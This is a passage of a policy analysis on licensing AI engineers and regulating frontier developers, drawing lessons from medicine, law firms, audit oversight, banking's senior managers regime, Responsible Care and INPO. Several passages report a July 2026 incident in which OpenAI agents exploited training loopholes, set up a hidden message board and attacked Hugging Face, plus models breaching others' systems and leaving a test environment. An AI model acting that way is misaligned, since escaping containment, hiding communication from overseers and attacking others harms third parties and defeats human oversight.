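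Sharma concludes from these premises that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a federal licence. A board would define which work requires a licence, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline members who broke them. The person who gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the testing, as an engineer is for work that carries their seal.

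The argument is weakest on speed. Sharma expects professionals to update their standards faster than legislators can. But Sharma's model of detailed standards, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, took thousands of experts six years to produce. At that pace, AI engineers who began such a manual in 2020, when GPT-3 was the leading language model, would have finished it in 2026.

Sharma would exempt research, arguing that a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This also leaves a gap in coverage, because a frontier developer may use a powerful model in-house for months before selling it, and its engineers could plausibly call that research. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, Schneier (2024) found an earlier version of the proposal appealing but doubted that it was feasible.

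### How far AI development resembles medicine

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine is the most useful challenge to Sharma's analogy, although he was writing about ethical principles rather than licences. He identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

The most basic difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients share an aim. Both want the patient to get well, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, affects the company that buys it and the people it rejects, and their interests conflict. The developer's own employer owes its main duty to shareholders.

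Medicine also has a long professional history. Doctors revised their standards after scandals such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does.

Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into decisions. Hospitals have ethics committees, policies and precedents to settle what a principle requires in a particular case, while AI developers often have only words such as "fairness". Sharma gives the example of COMPAS, a program that assesses whether defendants are likely to reoffend. A high score meant about the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Yet among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that the program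 could not be consistent across races in both respects, so somebody had to choose between them, and a code requiring engineers to "be fair" would not have settled which to prefer.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor faces lawsuits and the medical board, and AI developers face little that is comparable.

Sharma's best reply is that medicine once lacked most of this too. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped on the floor. Doctors campaigned for compulsory licences after a wave of malpractice suits, and medical schools lengthened their courses and introduced entrance examinations. On this view, a field's immaturity is a reason to license it. The history only partly supports Sharma, because bacteriology was also developing at the time. Licensing could spread good practice once scientists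 had found it, but AI researchers are still looking for reliable ways to make a model safe.

A licence would directly make developers accountable, and over time it might lead to norms and methods, but it would not give them a common aim. Civil engineering is a better model for such an aim than medicine, because an engineer owes a duty to everyone who might cross a bridge, regardless of who pays for it. But the engineer knows what the bridge is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to protect the public from uses nobody has thought of yet.

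Mittelstadt suggests that licensing start with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He warns that professional ethics tends to focus attention on unethical individuals rather than on the companies that employ them.

### The economic objection

A licence limits who may compete for a job. Critics of licensing argue that this raises prices and keeps capable people out without improving the work, and that established practitioners who control a licensing board have an interest in making entry hard. Sharma concedes that these criticisms have some merit. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the rules are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

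Sharma replies that such stories are not a reason to reject all licensing, and that even severe critics accept licences where customers cannot judge quality and mistakes are dangerous. AI seems to meet both conditions. To stop engineers from using the licensing board to exclude competitors, Sharma would give half its seats to people who do not practise, and have the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law against it. A portable licence might even help new companies, because engineers who left a large firm could show investors an independent credential.

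Knight and Leveson identified a problem that these safeguards do not solve. An examination hard enough to make software safer would exclude many people whom employers badly need, and an easy one would make little difference. Many good programmers have no degree in computer science, so requiring one would exclude some of them too.

The cost of training and examining engineers is trivial for a frontier developer, but it could be decisive for a three-person start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists. The economic objection is therefore strong if everyone who works on AI needs a licence, but fairly weak if only the few hundred people who might approve frontier models need one.

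Boards can also be too lenient. Sharma quotes a description of state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", and many Americans think they discipline doctors too slowly and secretively. The proposed remedy is to fund an AI board adequately and make its proceedings more open. This is sensible, but it depends on legislators continuing to fund the board.

### Who answers for the work of a large team

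Mittelstadt points out that large teams build AI systems, often across several countries, and that perhaps no single member understands the whole system. A harmful output can rarely be traced to one person's decision. Developers may also never meet the people their systems affect, whereas doctors usually know which patients they treated.

Sharma's answer is the Hyatt Regency rule, under which nobody could avoid responsibility by blaming a colleague. The rule would settle who answers to the board, but not whether that person could do the job properly. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a walkway and compare it with what the steel will bear, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model.

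A licensed engineer could certify that the company ran specified tests, that the published results match the records, and that the promised safeguards were working on a certain date. A disciplinary board could check each of these claims. An honest engineer would have to refuse to sign a broader statement that the model is safe. The engineer would also need access to the evidence and the authority to delay a release, which a licence does not automatically provide.

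Knight and Leveson also worried that, under personal liability, insurers and juries might decide what counts as good practice instead of engineers. They thought an engineer might have to choose between the safest design and the one easiest to defend in court. Sharma welcomes much the same pressure, because employers would probably pay for the insurance and so have a reason not to demand risky work. Both effects seem likely, and the balance between them would depend on how good the written standards were when the first cases reached court.

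### The campaign for registration in Britain

BCS, the chartered institute for IT, already has a code of conduct and can revoke a member's chartered status. In June 2024 it called for public registration of people in AI and other high-stakes technology jobs. Say (2024) reports in *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* that BCS also promised to revoke the chartered status of any member found in breach of its code after the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system. According to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*, the proposed standards would cover senior leaders as well as technical staff.

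In a YouGov survey that BCS published in October 2025, 82% of more than 2,000 British adults thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. BCS recommended requiring registration for every technology job in the public sector, including contractors' jobs, and setting up a public register for other high-impact work.

The survey shows that the idea is popular, though the published questions compared IT professionals with doctors and lawyers and did not mention cost. BCS also has an interest in the result, since it might run the register. Only 50% of respondents wanted an independent body such as BCS to uphold the standards.

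O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI with medicine and aviation at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. She described AI assurance, which means checking whether systems are safe and do what their suppliers claim, as an emerging profession. Four out of five BCS members in a recent survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification. Licensing the people who check AI may be easier than licensing everybody who builds it, because there are fewer checkers and their task is easier to define.

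Logan also mentioned an incident in July 2026. According to O'Sullivan, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure and set up a hidden message board. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

### A personal licence when AI writes the code

AI, not an engineer, wrote the attack on Hugging Face. AI also writes most of the ordinary code at the leading laboratories, so a rule that only licensed people may write that code would either stop much of the work or have no effect.

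The engineer's seal is better suited to this change, because unlicensed people have always done much of the work on a bridge. A licensed engineer could take responsibility for an AI agent's code as they do for a junior colleague's drawings. The difficulty is the amount of code to check. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes a day to a laboratory's software and an engineer can properly check 50 of them. The laboratory would need 200 licensed engineers who did nothing else. If other AI systems did the checking, the engineer would be signing for a process they had mostly not seen.

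The examination would also have to give less weight to programming skill than to the ability to supervise agents, notice when their reports are wrong and decide what they may do without permission. The ACM's old objection has some force here, because there is no settled body of knowledge to examine.

AI also weakens an engineer's power to refuse, on which much of Sharma's case depends. A hospital cannot use an unlicensed person to replace a doctor who refuses an order, but a laboratory might give a task an engineer refuses to an AI agent. The engineer's refusal would have force only if the law also forbade the company to train or release a model without a licensed person's approval.

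Under such a law, the person who approved the agents' training environment might have had to answer for the July attack. That would be fair if the person could have foreseen the loopholes and had the authority to close them, but much less fair if managers had set the deadline, limited the testing and then found somebody willing to sign. To stop managers from shifting responsibility in this way, the law would have to place duties on them and the company too, as banking law does.

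## Professional rules that bind firms: law, audit and banking

Disciplining one employee does little about the managers who set that employee's deadlines, so regulators in law, audit and banking also place duties on the firm. In England and Wales, law firms have their own code of conduct. In the United States, a public body inspects audit firms. British banks must name the executive responsible for each part of the business. All three regimes have run for at least ten years, long enough to assess which problems they detect or miss.

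### Law firms in England and Wales

Solicitors once owned their own firms, so a regulator that could discipline solicitors had authority over nearly everyone in charge. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed non-lawyers to own firms, and a regulator with power only over solicitors would have had little authority over these new owners. Since 2012 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has required firms to have two compliance officers, one for legal practice and one for finance.

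Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA Code of Conduct for Firms*, a firm must have effective systems for following the rules, keep records that show it follows them, and remain accountable for work it delegates to others. It must promptly report serious breaches, including its own, and may not punish anyone for reporting to the regulator. Its compliance officers must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the firm complies and that serious breaches are reported to the SRA. After a serious failure, the SRA can act against the firm, its managers, the compliance officers or the employee responsible.

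The fines are often too small for a frontier developer to notice. The Law Society's *Lack of customer due diligence identified by SRA as main cause* reports that the SRA issued 29 fines totalling £286,976 in one round of money-laundering cases, an average of just under £10,000. A disciplinary tribunal added five fines totalling £92,500 and three suspensions.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has also checked whether compliance officers do their job. Its staff visited 25 firms and interviewed 36 officers for *Compliance officers*. Only one legal-practice officer could describe the main requirements of the role. Over three years the 36 had received 1,377 internal reports and passed nine to the SRA, about one in 150. Many of the reports may have been trivial, so the ratio proves little by itself. It is more worrying that half the officers had never read the SRA's guidance on what to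 report, including all those who said they relied on their own experience to decide.

The officers spent an average of 26% of their time on compliance, and about three-quarters were also owners of the firm. An owner has the authority to stop a bad practice but may also profit from it. At Axiom Ince, a firm that grew quickly by buying others, the owner was the compliance officer for legal practice, finance and anti-money laundering. The Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince* records that when the firm stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. A founder who controlled an AI company and also signed its safety reports would be in much the same position.

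The Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA, then gave it binding directions for the first time. A year later, the consultants' report *LSB Section 32 Directions* (The Berkeley Partnership, 2026) judged that the SRA had fully completed 48 of 60 planned steps, but could not yet fully show that it was spotting risks earlier. Legal Futures' *Compliance officers have “poor” knowledge of obligations* reports that the SRA has consulted on banning sole owners from the compliance roles.

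### American audit firms after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. At the time, audit firms policed themselves through peer review, in which one firm checked another's work. After Enron and several other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave that job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

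A firm that audits companies listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and accept its inspections. These take place every year for firms with at least 100 such clients and at least every three years for firms with fewer. The inspectors pick some of the firm's audits and ask whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Suppose an auditor accepted a retailer's word that its warehouses held $200 million of goods. The inspectors could record a deficiency even if every item was there, because the auditor had not checked.

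The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, but it withholds part of the report at first. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months, according to a report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). In March 2026 the PCAOB published such criticisms of one firm that had missed the deadline (PCAOB, 2026). The same rule could suit reports on weaknesses in AI models, because it gives a company time to fix them and a reason to do so before the deadline.

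The Board can also punish auditors. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) counts 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, with penalties down by half to about $17.6 million. Listed companies and brokers pay for the system through a compulsory fee. Thomson Reuters (2026) puts the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before.

The best evidence that inspection works comes from the stock market. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reasoned that investors react more strongly to a company's profits if they trust the figures. For each announcement, they compared the profit with analysts' forecasts and measured how far the share price moved over three days, relative to what they would otherwise have expected. After inspections began, share prices moved almost 20% more for the same gap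 between profit and forecast, so a gap that used to move a share by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%.

Other things changed after Enron too, so the study needed comparison groups. For large auditors, it used foreign companies that traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. For small auditors, it compared those inspected early in the three-year rollout with those still waiting for their first inspection. Both comparisons showed an increase, but the second is more convincing because few other parts of the Act took effect on the same dates. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study.

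Gipper and colleagues measured investors' beliefs, which could improve even if audits did not. They also did not weigh the benefit against the cost. However, their review of earlier research suggests that auditors changed how they worked after inspections began.

The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. According to Thomson Reuters, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four firms' inspected audits in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The rate fell to 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

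The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a probability of about 1 in 14,000 that the latest improvement in results happened by chance, and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board, a plan the Senate dropped, and the SEC had replaced all but one of its members and cut its staff and budget. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can privately ask the board to change it. Unlike the year before, the board published no study explaining the improvement.

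It is plausible but unproven that inspectors have become more lenient. They still found serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits they checked at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, according to Flook (2026), so they were clearly still looking for problems. But these results would also fit if only the biggest firms had enough influence to get findings removed. If inspectors' findings are the main measure of an industry's conduct, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the industry has improved or inspections have become weaker.

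### British banks and their senior managers

Few senior British bankers were personally penalised for the failures behind the 2008 financial crisis. Committees had made many of the decisions, and regulators could rarely show that a particular person was at fault. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, requires banks to settle in advance who is responsible for what.

Curvestone AI's *The Senior Managers Regime and AI* describes the main parts of the regime. The regulator must approve the people who hold a bank's top posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the area it covers. The regime also includes rules of personal conduct. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could still do serious damage are fit for their jobs. If a payment system fails, the regulator can look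 up which executive was responsible for it, but must still prove that the executive did not take reasonable steps.

Enforcement under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has been rare. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, found that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations under the regime and won one case. The case most relevant to AI came later, in 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not get into their accounts. The executive had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready.

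The small number of cases could mean that bankers became more careful or that the regulators could not prove fault. The regulators' reviews give some support to the first explanation. In a PRA review in 2020, nearly all the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. An FCA review in 2019 found that banks had made a real effort, but many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. One specialist told Global Relay that directors take little interest in fines on companies but pay attention when they might be fined or disqualified themselves. This is plausible, but neither the reviews nor the count of cases measures how much harm the regime has prevented.

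Britain is now making the regime lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to take the certification rules out of statute and reduce the number of senior posts that need approval. According to the FCA, the regulators cut some of the paperwork in April 2026 but kept the principle that senior leaders are accountable. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the bill to amend the statute had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July.

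### The three lines of defence

A named executive can't personally check everything in a large bank, so banks divide the work into three "lines of defence". The first line is the staff who run the business and operate its controls, such as a limit on how much money a trader may risk. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who check that the limits make sense and that traders keep to them. The third line is auditors who took no part in either job, who in most banks work in an internal audit department. An outside firm also audits the accounts. A committee of the board, made up largely of directors with no management job at the bank, receives the auditors' reports and can make the executives act on them.

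In an AI company, the engineers who build a filter against hacking requests would be the first line. A separate safety team, the second line, would try to get past the filter. An auditor, the third line, would check whether the safety team had run its tests and whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses it found. If the head of product had hidden the results, the auditor could report them directly to the board committee. The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, copies this structure with an outside auditor as the third line, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes.

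The arrangement depends on the lines being separate. At Axiom Ince, one man largely filled all of them. A company with several thousand employees could fail in a less obvious way, because the second line may have to ask the first how the system works. If only the twelve people who built a model understand its training, a safety team of fifty may just be repeating what those twelve told it. The board committee is further removed, and may know only that every item on the form is marked green.

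### What these regimes have that AI lacks

The auditor who failed to count the retailer's stock broke a standard that other auditors accept. Many of the PCAOB's standards have hardly changed since 2002 and reflect rules that the industry had written for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*. The new regulator could start inspecting firms almost at once because it already had standards to check them against. Bank supervisors have rules on how much capital a bank must hold, and the SRA has rules on how a law firm handles clients' money.

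AI has no equivalent standards for the most important judgements. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* compared proposals for governing AI and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for depending on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. An inspector who found that a company had spent 300 hours trying to make its model help with a cyberattack would have no standard for deciding whether that was enough.

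This is a smaller obstacle for the duties in the SRA's code, most of which concern how a firm runs itself. A regulator can require a company to keep its test records, report serious breaches and not retaliate against whistleblowers without knowing how to make a model safe. A code of this kind could apply to AI companies now. Regulators could use it to discipline a company that ignored its own tests, but it would not help them if the company ran its tests faithfully and the tests were useless.

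The older regimes also have many similar cases to compare. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year, and for 2025 it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, and each releases only a few frontier models a year. Their methods differ and change quickly, so an unusual practice at one company might be either negligence or an improvement.

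A regulator can oversee an industry with only a few firms. Four firms audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market, and the PCAOB manages to inspect them. Having few companies also lets a regulator study each one closely. But it is hard to close one of five companies, especially if the government depends on its models, and all five companies know this.

The regulator also needs staff who understand the work. Auditors who move to the PCAOB can read a file much as they did in their old job. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which is more than the ordinary civil service pays. It proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The SEC has long experience of supervising such bodies but could not judge a model's ability to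 help with a biological weapon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise but is part of an agency that does not regulate.

An industry-funded body could be captured by the companies it regulates. Thomas would give independent members a majority on its board and let the government write a rule if the body failed to. A charge on companies that supply computing would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. These are sensible precautions, but the PCAOB also has independent funding and still came under political pressure from the government.

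### A senior managers regime for AI developers

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, proposed in the Law Gazette in December 2023 that Britain regulate AI developers the way it regulates people in finance. Both fields recruit from many backgrounds and job titles keep changing, so the rules would depend on what a person does. They would cover anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", including a salaried employee of a non-profit. Employers would have separate rules, and people harmed by an AI system could still sue.

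This definition is so wide that it has most of the problems of a general licence. The top tier of the banking regime fits frontier developers better, because it concentrates on people with the authority to delay a release. A company might have to name one executive for the security of its models, another for testing, and another for internal use of unreleased models. The chief executive would answer for the decision to release. The regulator would approve each appointment and keep the statements of responsibility.

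Such a regime would have been useful after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure. A regulator could have asked the executive responsible for that infrastructure what checks they had ordered and whether anyone had warned them. The TSB case suggests the regulator would not have needed to find out who wrote the faulty code, or whether a human wrote it.

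But the most serious difficulty is that it would have had to decide what steps were reasonable. Banks that merely use AI already face the same problem. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a committee of the British Parliament asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers about AI that might harm customers. For developers, a regulator could begin with clear cases, such as an executive who ignored a written warning or broke the company's own safety framework. It would struggle to judge an executive who followed a framework that turned out to be inadequate.

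Respondents to a consultation by British regulators opposed adding a separate responsibility for AI to the banking regime, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Their position is reasonable for a bank, where the head of lending can answer for an AI system that assesses loans, but less so for a company whose whole business is AI.

Turner and Goodman expect critics to say that regulation would slow growth. They reply that professionals would gain status, customers would trust the products more, and Britain could compete on quality. They give no figures, and the banking reforms show that the costs are real enough for a government to want to reduce them. Naming half a dozen executives would cost little for a company that spends billions on computing, but delays in approving them could matter more. If a head of security resigned and approval of a successor took four months, the regime could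 leave the company less secure in the meantime. Largely for this reason, Britain's April reforms give firms more time to apply after an unexpected change.

The job may also be hard to fill. Nobody in the SRA's review reported competition to be compliance officer, and 52% said the role caused them stress. An AI company might respond to personal liability by giving the title to someone too junior to refuse. Thomas proposes that developers appoint safety officers, who might need a licence to sign off tests. This would give the officers some standing, but they may have no say over the release date. The banking model is better on this point, provided the chief executive is among those who must sign.

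Banks in Britain need permission to operate, which lets a regulator refuse to approve their executives. AI developers need no such permission in the United States, where most of the frontier companies are, and a British law would have little power over executives in California. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce to oversee developers, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no duty to name an accountable executive. Congress could add that duty without licensing developers, by requiring companies to file the names and making those executives liable to fines if they failed to take reasonable steps. The government could then penalise unsuitable executives after something had gone wrong, but could not prevent their appointment.

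## Voluntary codes: chemicals, nuclear power and AI companies

Only an act of Congress could make American AI executives legally answerable for particular risks, but companies can adopt a voluntary code simply by signing it. AI companies have signed several since 2023, most recently at the White House in September 2026. A company that breaks one faces no fine, so a company in a hurry may have little reason to comply. Chemical makers and nuclear operators wrote their own codes decades ago, with very different results.

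### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies. According to Nash, trade associations tend to write environmental codes when citizens and the government think an industry lacks self-control or is unsafe.

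The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, for example, but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company might comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year every company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody from outside had to check. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

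King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. The two researchers used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release that year, and compared this with the actual figure:

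relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

If a dye plant released 70 units and similar plants released 50, its relative emissions would be 20, before some rescaling. A company's score was the average across its plants, with bigger plants counting for more. A falling score meant the company was improving faster than similar firms.

Members polluted more than comparable companies from the start, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. Progress sped up after 1990 because of companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than they had before it existed.

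King and Lenox's study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' pollution cuts, but weak evidence that it slowed them. When they gave each company its own baseline, to remove lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership among the companies studied grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study could not detect gains in worker safety or emergency planning.

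Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three problems that could produce this result. Companies with bad records join because they have the most to gain from a badge of good conduct (adverse selection). Once they join, they can make very little effort because nobody monitors them (moral hazard). They also benefit from the better reputation that other companies' efforts earn for the industry (free riding).

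These results describe the programme in the 1990s. By 2002, the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report directly credited the research with helping to improve the programme.

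### How nuclear operators inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. That year, the American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, although no law required it. Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

INPO describes its own methods in part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. It expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025, so an engineer may inspect another plant for INPO and soon afterwards have INPO inspect their own.

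An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The larger teams have 18 to 25 experts, who watch staff at work, put operating crews through simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with written standards that often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data for early signs of decline.

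Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives also had to attend a meeting on INPO's plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants had to answer for them in front of their peers. The chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at the two reactors of its Cook nuclear station but was less clear about two of the company's coal-fired units.

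If a utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and may finally suspend the utility's membership. Suspension would be expensive, because INPO sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer and the results affect premiums. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces INPO's origin to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the owners of every reactor must help pay for a serious accident at any of them. After Three Mile Island, each utility could see that it was in effect insuring the others.

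The NRC also inspects the plants and can shut them down. If INPO discovers that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice chosen to show the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says INPO also examines how a utility's head office performs, which the NRC typically does not.

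The nuclear industry's record is good. According to INPO, the typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to their lowest ever. Emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator is a member, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison with companies outside the programme, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose study King and Lenox cite, credits INPO with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. That seems plausible, but it rests on a weaker kind of evidence than the finding that Responsible Care failed.

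### What the nuclear operators had that the chemical makers lacked

A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to write a code without giving each company a reason to obey it. Shared fate is a popular explanation for INPO, and E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes INPO's founding premise as the belief that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Chemical companies believed something similar after Bhopal, but their code did little. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation through public relations, without reducing any pollution.

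The nuclear operators shared liability as well as a reputation, and public relations could not reduce what they owed after an accident. They also let inspectors into their plants, while chemical companies assessed their own compliance. A plant that did badly in an inspection faced consequences from its insurer and, in the worst case, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox conclude that a code probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can see what a company does and who gain nothing by being lenient.

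Nuclear operators also had little to lose by telling each other how equipment such as a pump had failed, because there were few of them and regulation limited competition between them. INPO does no lobbying for nuclear power because it fears that lobbying would damage its credibility. The chemical association, by contrast, began in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation and was still doing so when it wrote Responsible Care.

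Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. King's later review for the Tuck School of Business covered more programmes and found that the effective ones faced an outside threat, such as government regulation or pressure groups, and had clear, impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. They also had a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care had such a forum from the start, with thousands of meetings a year, so the threat and the checks look more important.

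### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first big AI code came from the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list 16 signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

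1. to have staff and outsiders try to make their models do dangerous things before release;
2. to share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. to protect unreleased models from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are;
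7. to do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public to understand it.

At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market. In September 2023 the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which extended the commitments to companies with less advanced models. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Donald Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

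In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the summit where the work began. Its 11 points include managing risks, protecting data, securing models and publishing reports on them. Governments adopted this code, and companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House commitments. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they apply the code, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to answer. Every company that takes part answers the same questions, but it reports on itself, much like companies that complete self-assessments in Responsible Care.

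AI companies made their most demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set out the level of risk that the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In principle this promise could stop a release, which none of the eight White House commitments would do. But each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

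### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon were among those who attended the meeting without signing.

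The Accord followed a summer of AI security incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model went beyond its test environment.

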